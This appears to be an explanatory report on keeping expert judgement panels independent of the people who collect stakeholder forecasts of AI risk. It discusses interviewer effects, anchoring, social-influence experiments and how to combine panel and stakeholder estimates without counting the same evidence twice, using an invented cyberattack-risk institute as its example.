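# Keeping expert panels independent of the people who supply and collect stakeholder forecasts of AI risk

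## Who supplies, collects and judges forecasts of AI risk

In an AI risk assessment, analysts estimate how likely some harm from artificial intelligence is and how bad it would be. Governments, AI companies and research institutes use the results to decide whether to release a system, regulate it or prepare for an accident. The estimates often come from two groups. *Stakeholders*, such as developers' staff, officials, and the firms and communities that would bear the harm, have an interest in the outcome of the assessment or in the decision it informs. A *judgement panel* consists of the experts whose estimates become the assessment's result. An institute can consult both groups to get two estimates of the same risk, but these may not be independent if one person gathers the stakeholders' forecasts and also sits on the panel.

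### Why the numbers come from people

Some risks, such as flood losses, don't need an expert panel because actuaries can check their models against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to show that AI risk modelling lacks such records, because the catastrophes that the models describe have not happened and nobody has documented the near misses well. Waiting for the catastrophes would settle which model was right, but the models exist to help people avoid them.

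Many smaller AI harms leave records. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates risks with documented harms, such as fraud and non-consensual imagery, from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists capability evaluations (tests of what a system can do) and expert assessments as the two main sources of evidence on catastrophic risks. A capability evaluation can show that a model writes working malware, but not how many criminals will use the model or what the victims will lose.

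Even where data exist, the probability depends on how someone words the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that some interaction does so during a year. As an illustration, if each use of a system independently carried a one-in-a-billion chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm over a billion uses would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. For an event such as the use of AI to build a biological weapon, there is no per-use rate to start from.

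A frequency probability is the share of observed cases in which something happens, so it is of little use when there are no cases. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that risk scientists often use subjective probabilities instead, which express how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. The person may also give a range, such as 2% to 15%, when a single figure would be too precise.

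*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining such estimates from experts, together with their uncertainty and their reasons. It is structured because experts' unaided estimates, and especially their statements of uncertainty, are often biased, according to psychological research cited in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). Nuclear regulators have long used the method, for example to estimate how often a reactor might lose its coolant. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) says that anyone who can collect data should do that instead. Elicitation draws together what people already know and doesn't necessarily add to it.

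Policymakers want estimates of AI risk before the data are available. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because early action can lock in measures that don't work, while delay can leave society exposed. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without some empirical data to calibrate on. Panels therefore look for whatever material they can get, and the people closest to the systems often have a stake in the estimates.

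### The roles and what passes between them

A *sponsor* pays for the assessment, owns its products and sets the question, which needs to be exact. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim for claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages", which a reader can at least compare with a threshold.

A *collector* recruits stakeholders, asks them questions and records or summarises their answers. Stakeholders give the collector *stakeholder input*, which may be a forecast, an estimate or a statement of concern. Their interests differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged AI users and affected stakeholders most vulnerable to the risks, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with them. Someone who would suffer the harm and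 someone who would pay for the precautions may want a report to emphasise different numbers.

The collector then usually passes on a summary, and must decide which worry to put first, whether to mention an outlier separately, and whether to record "maybe one in five, I don't know" as 20%.

*Panelists* work from the question, the technical evidence and, at some point, the collector's summary, and they give estimates with reasons. The point at which they see the summary matters a good deal. A *facilitator* runs their discussion and normally gives no estimates, but makes sure that panelists hear each other's arguments and that their individual estimates are preserved. An *integrator*, who may be one person or a team, combines those estimates into the final result, which goes back to the sponsor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes the sponsor's legal ownership of the deliverables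 from the panel's collective intellectual ownership of the results, which the panel must be able to defend.

Organisations divide the work differently. In the Commission's scheme, the panelists are called "proponent experts", "resource experts" supply technical knowledge without making judgements, and the lead integrator typically also runs the workshops. *Role overlap*, where one person holds two of the roles of stakeholder, collector, panelist, integrator or sponsor, is therefore not always a mistake. It depends on which two roles the person holds and what they learn in one that could affect the other.

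The *International AI Safety Report* shows how one large AI assessment divided these roles, although it synthesises research rather than giving a panel's probability. Its writers jointly had full discretion over the content. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have an interest in what it says, commented on a draft as industry reviewers. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. In the terms used here, the developers gave stakeholder input and the writers judged it. The separation is less clear for civil-society bodies. Bengio and colleagues list the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI both as employers of writers and as reviewers, though this overlap does not necessarily mean that anyone reviewed their own text.

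The same person can end up in more than one role because there aren't enough experts. Jackson and colleagues report that domain experts are scarce, and that those who also understand AI development well are even scarcer. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from such people to complete one risk model. In the companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the risk models, and language models were used to produce the estimates for the rest. An institute that finds someone who can discuss technical work with developers will be tempted to have that person both conduct the interviews and judge the forecasts.

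### Who fills the roles in tournaments, surveys and companies

In a *forecasting tournament*, many people answer the same questions about dated, checkable events, and the organiser scores them once the outcomes are known. The organiser also collects and combines their forecasts. The entrants serve as the panel, and may include employees of AI developers as well as *superforecasters*, who are generalists with an accurate record in earlier tournaments. A tournament doesn't need a separate group of stakeholders.

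In an expert survey, researchers choose the respondents, send them the questions and combine the answers, so they act as collectors and integrators while the respondents form the panel. A *Delphi study* has several rounds, and between them the experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The people who write that summary do some of a facilitator's work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method with 272 experts.

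The roles overlap most when an AI developer elicits forecasts internally. The company is both sponsor and stakeholder, and its employees may supply, collect and judge the forecasts, partly because outsiders may lack access to unreleased models. Some participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper wanted developers to build at least the baseline risk models, which outside evaluators could then challenge.

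### Three meanings of independence

Sponsors often call their panels independent, but a panel can be independent in one sense and not in others. The word can mean that the panelists have no stake in the answer, that they don't share one another's errors, or that they answered before seeing what anyone else had said.

A panelist is *disinterested* if nothing they earn, own or belong to depends on the answer. Conflict-of-interest rules address disinterest in this sense. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires its experts to submit detailed, public declarations of interest and keep them up to date. These declarations reveal shareholdings and consultancies but much less about a conviction that an expert has argued for in print over ten years.

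Two panelists have *uncorrelated errors* if learning that one of them is too high tells you nothing about whether the other is too high as well. This property makes a panel better than one good expert. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends diverse panels because they average out individual biases, and averaging does that only to the extent that the biases differ. Suppose that each of *n* panelists makes errors that centre on zero with standard deviation σ, and that any two panelists' errors have correlation ρ. The error of their plain average then has standard deviation

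σ × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ).

If four panelists each err by about 10 percentage points and their errors are uncorrelated, their average errs by about 5. With a correlation of 0.5, it errs by about 7.9, and adding any number of panelists with the same correlation would not bring it below 7.1. If all of them lean the same way on average, the error is larger than these figures, because averaging does not reduce a shared bias.

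An estimate is *blind* if the panelist gave it before seeing anyone else's answer. The same panelist can give a blind estimate and later a revised one that isn't blind, and a Delphi study deliberately collects both. Some organisers also restrict contact with the panel. TERA's *Peer Review Participant Roles*, which covers a scientific review service, describes meetings for which sponsors and authors agree not to communicate with the panel beforehand. TERA usually doesn't announce who is on the panel.

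A security vendor's employee who writes down her estimate alone and seals it in an envelope gives a blind estimate, but she still has an interest because fear of cyberattacks sells her employer's product. Her errors may even differ usefully from those of academics on the same panel. A retired official with no stake in the matter who reads the stakeholders' forecasts before answering is disinterested but not blind. Two disinterested professors might never compare notes but rely on the same benchmark of hacking puzzles. If success at puzzles is a poor guide to real attacks, both will be wrong in the same direction.

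Murray and colleagues had a language model answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, then averaged one estimate from each. None of these simulated experts has a salary at risk or needs to see another's answer. But Jackson and colleagues warn that a language model's estimates reflect its training data, so a gap in that data could bias all five estimates in the same direction. The varied profiles and the randomness in the model's output spread the answers out, but that spread is not evidence that their errors are uncorrelated. It is also debatable whether the model is disinterested, since Jackson and colleagues see a circularity in using such systems to estimate the risk from systems like themselves.

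### An invented case

The sponsor in this example is an institute that, like everyone in it, is invented. It wants to know the probability that a single AI-assisted cyberattack will cause at least $10 billion in losses before the end of 2030.

Twelve stakeholders give forecasts: four employees of AI developers, three government officials, three heads of security at hospitals and power companies, and two insurers. Each gives a probability and the reasons for it in an hour-long interview. Five panelists then give their own estimates. They are two security researchers, an economist who studies cyber losses, a superforecaster and a specialist in testing AI models. One member of the institute's staff facilitates the panel's meeting, and another, the integrator, combines the five estimates. The institute plans to publish the stakeholders' forecasts beside the panel's result and will treat agreement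 between the two as a reason for confidence.

The specialist in testing AI models conducted all twelve interviews. She was the obvious choice because she knew the systems well enough to follow up when a developer's engineer gave a vague answer. She owns no shares in any of the companies and has declared this, so she is disinterested by the usual test.

The institute wants the panel's first estimates to be blind to the stakeholders' numbers. Four of them are, but the panelist who conducted the interviews has heard all twelve forecasts, along with the arguments and the tone of voice, and she can't forget them when she writes her own. If they change her estimate, that is *contamination*, a change in one set of judgements caused by contact with another set that the organisers meant to keep separate. It can spread once the panel starts talking, because she is the only person in the room who can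 say what the developers really think.

The interviewer could also have influenced the stakeholders' forecasts. She had a view of the risk before the first interview, and she chose the follow-up questions and wrote the summary. Suppose the stakeholders' median and the panel's result come out within two points of each other. Because she helped produce both, the institute can't tell from the numbers alone how much of the agreement came from her, even though it would like to report that two separate groups reached the same answer.

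## How a collector who also judges can distort stakeholder forecasts

The testing specialist in the invented case can shift the stakeholders' forecasts without cheating. Suppose that before the first interview she puts the probability of a $10 billion attack at about 10%. She makes dozens of small decisions between choosing whom to call and handing in her summary, and most of them can move the forecasts towards 10% while looking like ordinary care.

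### Where a collector can move the answers

A collector who also judges the risk will mostly think of interviewing people she has met through her work, who have probably seen the same test results and drawn similar conclusions. A collector without an estimate of her own might also start with acquaintances, but she wouldn't feel that interviewing someone who always says 50% would waste an hour. Even when the invitation is careful, the sample depends on who replies. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* analyzes Vael Gates's conversations about AI risk. Gates left AI safety out of the invitation and presented the interviews as an ordinary academic survey, but few people replied, and Gates acknowledged that this biased the sample.

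The institute has fixed the wording of the event, but the collector still has to explain it. She can dwell on how hard it would be to prove that AI had assisted an attack, or on how many attackers already use AI. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed the influence of much smaller differences between questions, such as the order of the options and whether a middle option is offered. AI researchers' forecasts are also sensitive to wording.

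Stakeholders often want a figure to start from. The collector could tell them how many past cyberattacks have cost $10 billion, which makes a high forecast look strange, or how quickly losses have grown, which makes it look reasonable. Both are relevant. But if the number of past attacks convinced her that her own forecast should be 10%, she will probably think of that number as background and of the growth in losses as an argument.

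A collector who finds an answer of 8% unsurprising is likely to question an answer of 40% more closely during the interview. The person who said 40% has to defend it and can hear the doubt in her questions. Visible interest can distort answers as much as doubt can. *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a guide by Meyer and Booker that draws on their own projects with reactor and fusion experts, describes an interviewer who leans forward at a remark, after which the expert unconsciously exaggerates on that topic. It also describes an engineer, an economist and a decision analyst who met the same military experts about a manufacturing problem. Each thought the problem belonged to her own discipline, asked for the details that discipline needed, and believed the answers had confirmed her view.

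Interviewers can also affect the result by not asking a question. *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a large study by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago, reports that US labour surveys before 1942 missed many people who worked. A change of procedure raised the employment estimate by about a million people, mainly those previously classified as housewives or students. One possible explanation was that enumerators who found a woman doing housework saw no need to ask whether she also had a job.

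Asking outliers to reconsider is a normal part of elicitation, but it can change the average forecast. Suppose the twelve forecasts, in per cent, are 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 60. Their mean is 17.1 and their median is 11. If the specialist asks the two highest forecasters to reconsider and each halves their figure, the mean falls to 12.9 and the median stays at 11. To be fair, she could also ask the two lowest. But if they double their figures, the mean rises only to 13.3, so even a symmetrical rule can lower the mean when most forecasts are close to zero.

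If she instead discards the 40 and the 60 because she thinks those two people misunderstood the question, the mean drops to 10.5 and the median to 9, both close to the 10% she started with. She may be right about them, but the person who said 8% may have misunderstood it just as badly, and she had no reason to check that answer because it was already close to 10%.

A collector who also judges has the most room to distort a forecast when the stakeholder won't give a number. Meyer and Booker cite research in which experts took "small chance" to mean anything from 1% to 40%, so a collector who has to turn the phrase into a figure can easily choose one near her own. Silence is also hard to code, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a write-up of 17 semi-structured interviews, warns that when some respondents held a view, this doesn't imply that the others disagreed. It also acknowledges uncontrolled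 framing effects and delays between interview and write-up of one to four months, and in one case a year. *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* argues more generally that freedom in collecting and interpreting data makes researchers more likely to find support for what they already believe.

A collector who isn't on the panel would make some of these mistakes too, since anyone who knows the field has a view. But the specialist has a further motive because she will have to defend her 10% to four colleagues on the panel, and a dozen forecasts near 10% would make that easier.

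### What stakeholders do when the interviewer is also a judge

Stakeholders already have reasons to influence the results, and the specialist's second role as a panelist gives them more. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer believes the risk is 25% but reports 5%, hoping to keep regulators away. In the list above, this lowers the stakeholders' median from 11% to 9%. If the engineer's account also persuades the specialist to cut her own panel estimate by ten points, the simple average of the five panelists' estimates falls by two points. The two results then agree as closely as before, so the institute gets no warning.

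Stakeholders may shade their forecasts up as well as down. A hospital's head of security might say 60% to get a bigger budget, and a different engineer might give a high forecast because a dangerous model sounds powerful. Someone who assumes that the interviewer knows more about testing may ask what the others said and give a similar number. An official who thinks the institute's question is a bad one may not say so to a person who is going to help answer it.

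A stakeholder's forecast can be distorted by *deliberate shading*, where they report a number they don't believe, or by *unconscious accommodation*, where the interview changes their answer without their noticing. Meyer and Booker say that people who conform to a group generally don't realise they have changed their judgement, and they describe similar pressure from an interviewer's facial expression, intonation and choice of words. They expect the pressure to be weaker by telephone and weaker still by mail. The effect may also outlast the interview, since an expert who wrongly agrees that he used some step to solve a problem may start using that step on later problems.

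An institute could try to distinguish stakeholders who deliberately shade their forecasts from those who accommodate the interviewer. Stakeholders who shade on purpose should answer differently once they learn that the interviewer isn't on the panel and won't pass on any names, even if the interview is otherwise the same. Those who accommodate are responding to the interviewer's cues, so the forecast they give aloud at the end of the interview should differ from the one they wrote before it. Neither comparison fully separates the two, because a stakeholder can do both and a good argument can also change a forecast.

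Self-interest is harder to detect when the forecaster is sincere. In what Meyer and Booker call wishful thinking, a person's hopes affect what they really expect, so promising confidentiality won't help. They saw it in only a few of their own projects, in which managers had to forecast whether their work would reach its milestones on schedule. Employees of an AI developer are in a somewhat similar position when they forecast whether their company's safeguards will hold. Meyer and Booker's remedy is to make people explain their answers in detail, which exposes estimates with little support.

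### How large the effects have been

Meyer and Booker present their advice on bias as drawn from experience, and they note that an expert's answer usually can't be compared with the one the expert would have given without the bias. Survey experiments can make that comparison between groups of respondents. The experiments described here cover health, ageing and private behaviour, not AI forecasting.

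Smit, Dijkstra and van der Zouwen (1997), in *Suggestive Interviewer Behaviour in Surveys*, interviewed 235 people aged 55 or over in a small Dutch town. They randomly assigned ten interviewers to three styles of questioning. Every interviewer asked whether the respondent had had to adapt to getting older, and waited for a first reaction. Interviewers using the neutral style then read out three possible answers that fitted that reaction, while those using the most suggestive style offered only "often" or "not often". With the neutral style, 46% of respondents chose "now and then", compared with 19% with the most suggestive style.

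The interviewers then asked for reasons, and some steered the conversation towards contacts with family and friends. When respondents later rated from 0 to 100 how much ageing had affected those contacts, the median was 50 after the steering and 15 after neutral questions. Other interviewers steered towards money, but the median rating for finances was 10 with or without the steering.

A move from 15 to 50 is alarming, but only three or four interviewers used each style, so differences between interviewers could explain part of it. The researchers had also told the interviewers to steer respondents, but ordinary interviewers do it too. In 317 transcribed exchanges with follow-up questions, Smit and colleagues found suggestive questions in nearly a quarter, typically yes-or-no questions that offered the respondent a ready-made answer.

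Clarke, Sproston and Thomas (2003), in *An investigation into expectation-led interviewer effects in health surveys*, tested expectations more directly. They ran two otherwise identical surveys, but in the briefing for one, they told interviewers about a supposed link between childhood and adult health. They found no consistent sign that this affected the answers, apart from a small effect on questions that asked people to recall detailed quantities. Those questions may be the most similar to a request for a probability, although they involve memory rather than forecasting. A remark at a briefing is also a much weaker influence than an estimate the interviewer has to defend.

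Sudman, Bradburn and colleagues (1977), in *Modest Expectations*, found little to worry about either. In 1,172 interviews that included questions about gambling, marijuana and sex, differences between interviewers accounted for about 7% of the variance in answers. The interviewers' prior expectations contributed only a small part of that, and Sudman and colleagues concluded that researchers can ignore these expectations in most practical situations. The interviewers worked in their home areas, so some of the 7% may come from differences between places.

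However, 7% matters more when there is only one interviewer. In a survey with dozens of interviewers, their individual effects largely cancel out, but the specialist's effect is in all twelve forecasts. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and 7% of the variance comes from the interviewer, her effect has a standard deviation of √0.07 × 10, or about 2.6 points, however many people she interviews. Other differences between the twelve stakeholders would give their mean a standard error of √(0.93/12) × 10, or about 2.8 points. Her effect on the mean would then be about as large as the effect of which twelve people she happened to interview. Using 7% for AI forecasts is a guess, and the real share may be nowhere near it.

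Gates's interviews are the closest AI case, although they weren't an experiment. They covered arguments about AI risk, including the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it caused them to do something new in their work. These are self-reports without a comparison group, and someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument hasn't necessarily been misled. But an institute that wants to know what stakeholders already thought should collect their forecasts before the conversation starts.

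### The case for an interviewer who knows the subject

A collector who knew nothing about AI would also distort the forecasts, perhaps more. Suppose one of the insurers says 30%. The specialist asks what kind of attack he has in mind, and he describes a year's worth of ransomware. The institute asked about a single attack, and his forecast for that is 4%. An interviewer who only read out the questions would have recorded 30%.

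The National Research Council's *Eliciting Expert Judgment* (1983) concludes that there are many more opportunities for misinterpretation than most people suppose, and that the particular mistakes are hard to imagine. They are more likely between people from different cultures who have had little contact, such as a survey firm's interviewer and an AI engineer. An interviewer's presence may also help. *The Role of the Interviewer in Producing Mode Effects* (Hope, Campanelli and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis that it makes the task easier and motivates people to answer accurately, though it reduces their privacy.

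Some evidence favours leading questions. Smit and colleagues cite one experiment in which answers to leading questions were no more distorted than other answers, and another in which directive questions could increase the reporting of controversial behaviour. An engineer whose employer prefers silence might open up to an interviewer who assumes that every developer has had a near miss.

NORC considered the bolder argument that a sensitive interviewer's expectations may come closer to the truth than the respondent's words, because people deceive themselves, answer casually or hide things. If the engineer says 5% in a tone that suggests otherwise, the specialist's guess of 20% could well be more accurate. NORC replied that interviewers differ in what they expect, and that nobody reading the results can separate the respondent's words from the interviewer's interpretation. Its examples include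 two Royal Air Force psychiatrists who assessed comparable groups of trainee pilots. One recorded anxiety in 14% of the pilots he diagnosed with phobias, and the other in 54%. Both knew their subject, and an air force that employed only one of them would not have discovered how much the results depended on the psychiatrist.

NORC's reply seems right for stakeholder forecasts. The specialist's guess about what the engineer really believes is useful, but she should record it in a signed note and leave the engineer's 5% unchanged. The argument for expertise also supports using an interviewer who understands AI, but that person needn't sit on the panel.

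### Scripts, second interviewers and blind coding

A fixed script can keep much of the specialist's knowledge if she helps write it. Meyer and Booker recommend intensive pilot testing, face to face with one expert at a time, to learn how people interpret each instruction, question and response option. If the specialist had tried her questions on an insurer outside the twelve, she might have discovered the confusion about ransomware and added "one attack, not a year's total" for everyone.

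But interviewers tend to depart from a script when something goes wrong. Smit and colleagues found that interviewers suggested answers especially when they were repairing an exchange, often because the respondent had answered before hearing the options. A stakeholder who says "one in five, I don't know" halfway through the question creates this situation. The script should therefore tell the interviewer how to repair it, by reading the question again, asking for a number from 0 to 100 and writing it down. It should call for the same follow-up questions after 8% as after 40%, worded generally or in the stakeholder's own words. If the stakeholder also writes down a forecast before any discussion, the insurer's correction from 30% to 4% can go in a second column, so that the integrator can see both numbers. Clarke and colleagues' result is mildly encouraging here because their interviewers were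 collecting standardised information, although they didn't compare scripted interviews with unscripted ones.

A script does little to stop the engineer from deliberately shading a forecast, because the engineer still knows who is asking. To reduce that, the institute needs a second interviewer who understands AI and has no seat on the panel. This person will have opinions but no estimate to defend, and persuading them doesn't directly influence a panelist.

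If the specialist has to do some of the interviews herself, the institute could divide the stakeholders at random between her and the other interviewer and compare the results. But twelve interviews are too few to reveal much. With six each and a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 points. NORC also points out that comparing interviewers can't reveal an expectation they all share. If both interviewers expect 10%, for example, their results may agree because both are biased toward that figure.

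NORC's laboratory experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the same answers to record. The 114 participants listened to two recorded interviews in which an actor played an isolationist and then a well-read supporter of American intervention abroad. At certain points both characters gave the same lukewarm answer, and NORC compared how the listeners coded it. Any difference had to come from what the listeners had already concluded about the speaker. An institute could run a similar test before its first interview by playing candidates two recordings that contain the same phrase, "small chance", and comparing the numbers they write down.

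The same design suggests how to arrange blind coding. *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping* describes *masking*, in which researchers keep an experimenter unaware of information that could affect how they treat participants. A coder of stakeholders' free-text answers shouldn't know who spoke, whom they work for or what the specialist's own estimate is. NORC's listeners formed their impressions from the speaker's earlier answers, so the coder should also receive the answers sorted by question, in a random order, rather than one interview at a time. Some answers, such as "I'd double that", will be unclear without the speaker's earlier answers, so the coder needs to be able to mark them as unclear and have someone ask the stakeholder. In a field as small as AI testing, the coder may recognise the speaker anyway. Blind coding also happens after the interview, so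 it can't undo a leading question or recover a doubt that the stakeholder never mentioned. Its value for AI forecasts is inferred from experiments like NORC's.

For the invented institute, it is probably best for the specialist to write and pilot the script and for someone else to do the interviews. She can answer technical queries in writing without seeing any forecasts, and stay on the panel. The interviews will miss some follow-up questions that only she would have thought of, but the interviewer can ask the stakeholders a few of these afterwards, as long as everyone gets the same ones.

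## How stakeholder forecasts distort a panel's estimates

Even an accurate record of what the twelve stakeholders think can distort the panel's estimates if the wrong person sees it or someone sees it too early. A panelist who has read "20%" may keep her own estimate too close to that number. The integrator may count the stakeholders' evidence twice, once as part of the panel's estimate and again separately. The five panelists may also agree about cyberattacks only because they relied on the same summary and repeated its mistakes.

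### Anchoring on a number already seen

*Anchoring* means adjusting too little from a number one has already seen. A panelist who would have said 2% on her own might read that the stakeholders said 20%, find this much too high, and work down to 8%, the first figure that doesn't look absurd to her. If she had worked up from zero, she might have stopped at 3%. Either way, she would feel that she had made up her own mind.

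A panelist who moves towards the stakeholders' number isn't necessarily making a mistake. If the 20% comes from engineers who have seen attacks that their companies never disclosed, she should raise her estimate, and an institute that withheld the forecast from her would waste good evidence. She is anchoring only if she moves further than the evidence behind the number justifies, and someone who sees only her final 8% can't tell whether she did. The integrator can ask her what she learned apart from the number, but she may fairly answer "they know the systems better than I do," which an anchored panelist would also say.

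The panelist who conducts the interviews can write down her own estimate before the first interview. That gives the integrator one estimate that the stakeholders haven't influenced, but the twelve forecasts the panelist then hears can still affect her later estimates.

### Two experiments on seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and were paid for accuracy, not for agreeing with each other. Before each new attempt, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and no answers but their own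 on the remaining two.

In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, students who saw other people's answers moved their own closer together, but their groups didn't become significantly more accurate. The answers often clustered in the wrong place, which left the truth near the edge of the range. The researchers scored each group by counting the answers on whichever side of the truth had fewer, so the top score was 6, for six answers on each side. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one. It also made the students more confident, which ought to worry a sponsor who takes a panel's confidence as a sign of quality. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger. When people learn each other's estimates, a biased crowd clusters more tightly around its biased answer and seems to have reached agreement.

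The groups' collective error in the Zurich study fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, although the study's title suggests that it rose. The reason looks a lot like anchoring, because a few enormous guesses had inflated the averages. For Switzerland's population density, the mean first guess was 2,644 people per square kilometre, the median was 130 and the true figure was 184. Most students had guessed too low, so an inflated average pulled them up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues warn that other questions might not produce this lucky effect.

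The individual students must have improved too, for a purely arithmetical reason. For squared errors,

error of the average = average individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the variance of the estimates around their own average. Imagine that the truth is 5% and two panelists say 1% and 11%. Their average is 6%, with a squared error of 1. Their individual squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26, and the diversity is 25. After talking, they say 5% and 7%. The average is still 6%, but the individual squared errors are now 0 and 4, so they average 2, and the diversity is 1. Both panelists have learned something, and the panel's result is no better. Becker (2018), in a dissertation called *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, cites a re-analysis by Farrell that found this improvement among the Zurich students. Becker also argues that the Zurich study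 was too small to detect an improvement in the groups' own estimates.

Becker had already tested this with two colleagues in a larger experiment (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017). They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone and then had two chances to revise. The experimenters put 1,040 of them into groups of 40. In thirteen groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In the other thirteen, the experimenters picked one person at random as the centre. The other 39 saw only that person's answer, and the person at the centre saw the average of theirs. The remaining 320 people revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

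In the groups where everyone had equal influence, the error of the average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, and it fell in twelve of the thirteen groups. The typical individual's error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Among those who revised alone, the error of the average hardly changed. The groups seem to have improved because people whose first answers were more accurate tended to move less, so the average shifted towards them. That tendency remained after Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each person was from the number they saw.

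In the groups with a person at the centre, the result depended on that person. When the centre's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it pulled the other way, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out across the experiment. Nobody could have chosen a reliable centre in advance, because a person's accuracy on one question was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the next (the correlations were about 0.03 to 0.04). A specialist in testing AI models is a more reliable guide to AI than a random stranger is to the number of sweets in a jar, but nobody knows how much better she is at forecasting $10 billion attacks.

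The experiment also shows roughly how far people move toward a number they are shown. More than four-fifths of first revisions fell between the person's own answer and the number shown, or matched one of the two. In those revisions, people gave their own answer an average weight of 63% and the number shown 37%. At those weights, a panelist who starts at 2% and sees 20% ends up at 8.7%. This needn't be a bias. If someone sees the average of four strangers who are each as accurate as she is, and all five make independent errors, she should give her own answer only a fifth of the weight. By that standard, many people moved too little. The experiment can't show how far a panelist would move if she saw the number first, because participants committed to an answer before seeing anyone else's.

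The results of the two experiments are more alike than the papers' conclusions. In both, people who saw others' answers became more alike and more accurate individually, but the papers differ on whether the average also improves. The pattern of influence does not seem to explain the difference, because everyone in the Zurich groups had an equal say too. Becker's explanation, that the Zurich study had too few participants, is plausible because a gain of about a tenth is easy to miss. The studies also differ in what they count as damage, since Lorenz and colleagues are concerned with whether the range of answers still contains the truth, and it can stop doing so even when the average doesn't change.

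Later work has tried to identify when influence helps. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation, the extent to which a few people have most of the influence, the key property of the network. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that centralisation alone doesn't determine whether influence helps, because its effect depends on where the first estimates lie. That fits the population-density question, where the mean was far too high but most people had guessed too low. If most people had guessed slightly too high, the same inflated mean would have pulled them away from the truth.

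If the specialist is the only panelist who has heard the stakeholders, the panel resembles a group with one person at the centre, at least for that evidence. Giving all five panelists the same written forecasts would spread the influence more evenly. The institute could show them every forecast or only the average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that the two improved accuracy by similar amounts. In the Zurich study, however, the true answer moved further towards the edge of the range of estimates when students saw only the average. Showing all twelve forecasts seems better for the panel, because panelists who saw only an average of 17% wouldn't know that one person said 60%.

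Both experiments used questions with known answers, and participants exchanged only numbers. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out authority and group pressure. A real panel has both, and its members also exchange arguments, which can make them wiser or just more persuasive. Neither experiment involved AI risk, so applying the results to AI risk panels is an extrapolation.

### Counting the same forecast twice

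Even if every panelist weighs the stakeholders' forecasts perfectly, the integrator can count those forecasts twice by combining them with panel estimates that already reflect them.

An institute can soundly use stakeholder forecasts in two ways. It can keep the stakeholders and the panel apart until both have finished, then have the integrator combine the two figures using weights that anyone can inspect. Or it can give the panel the forecasts as evidence, along with the technical material, and treat the panel's estimate as final. Keeping the groups apart makes any agreement between them informative, but the panelists can't find out that, for example, a 60% forecast came from somebody who misread the question. Panelists who read the forecasts can judge the reasons behind them and discount obvious self-interest. But they can't say exactly how much weight they gave the stakeholders, and their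 agreement with the stakeholders no longer counts as confirmation.

An institute introduces an error if it lets the panel read the stakeholders' forecasts and then combines the two groups' figures as if the panel had not seen them. The size of the error is easiest to see in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of −1.39, while a probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 and log-odds of −3.89. Let *s* be the stakeholders' forecast, here 20%, and *x* the estimate that the panel would reach from its own evidence, here 2%. Suppose that each has an independent error with variance 1 on the log-odds scale. An error of one standard deviation would then turn a true 20% into about 8% or 40%.

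Since the two are equally reliable, the best combination gives them equal weight:

(*s* + *x*)/2 = (−1.39 − 3.89)/2 = −2.64, or about 6.7%.

The variance of this combination is 1/2, which both sound designs can reach. The integrator does the averaging in the separate design, while in the other the panel does it and the integrator does not adjust the result.

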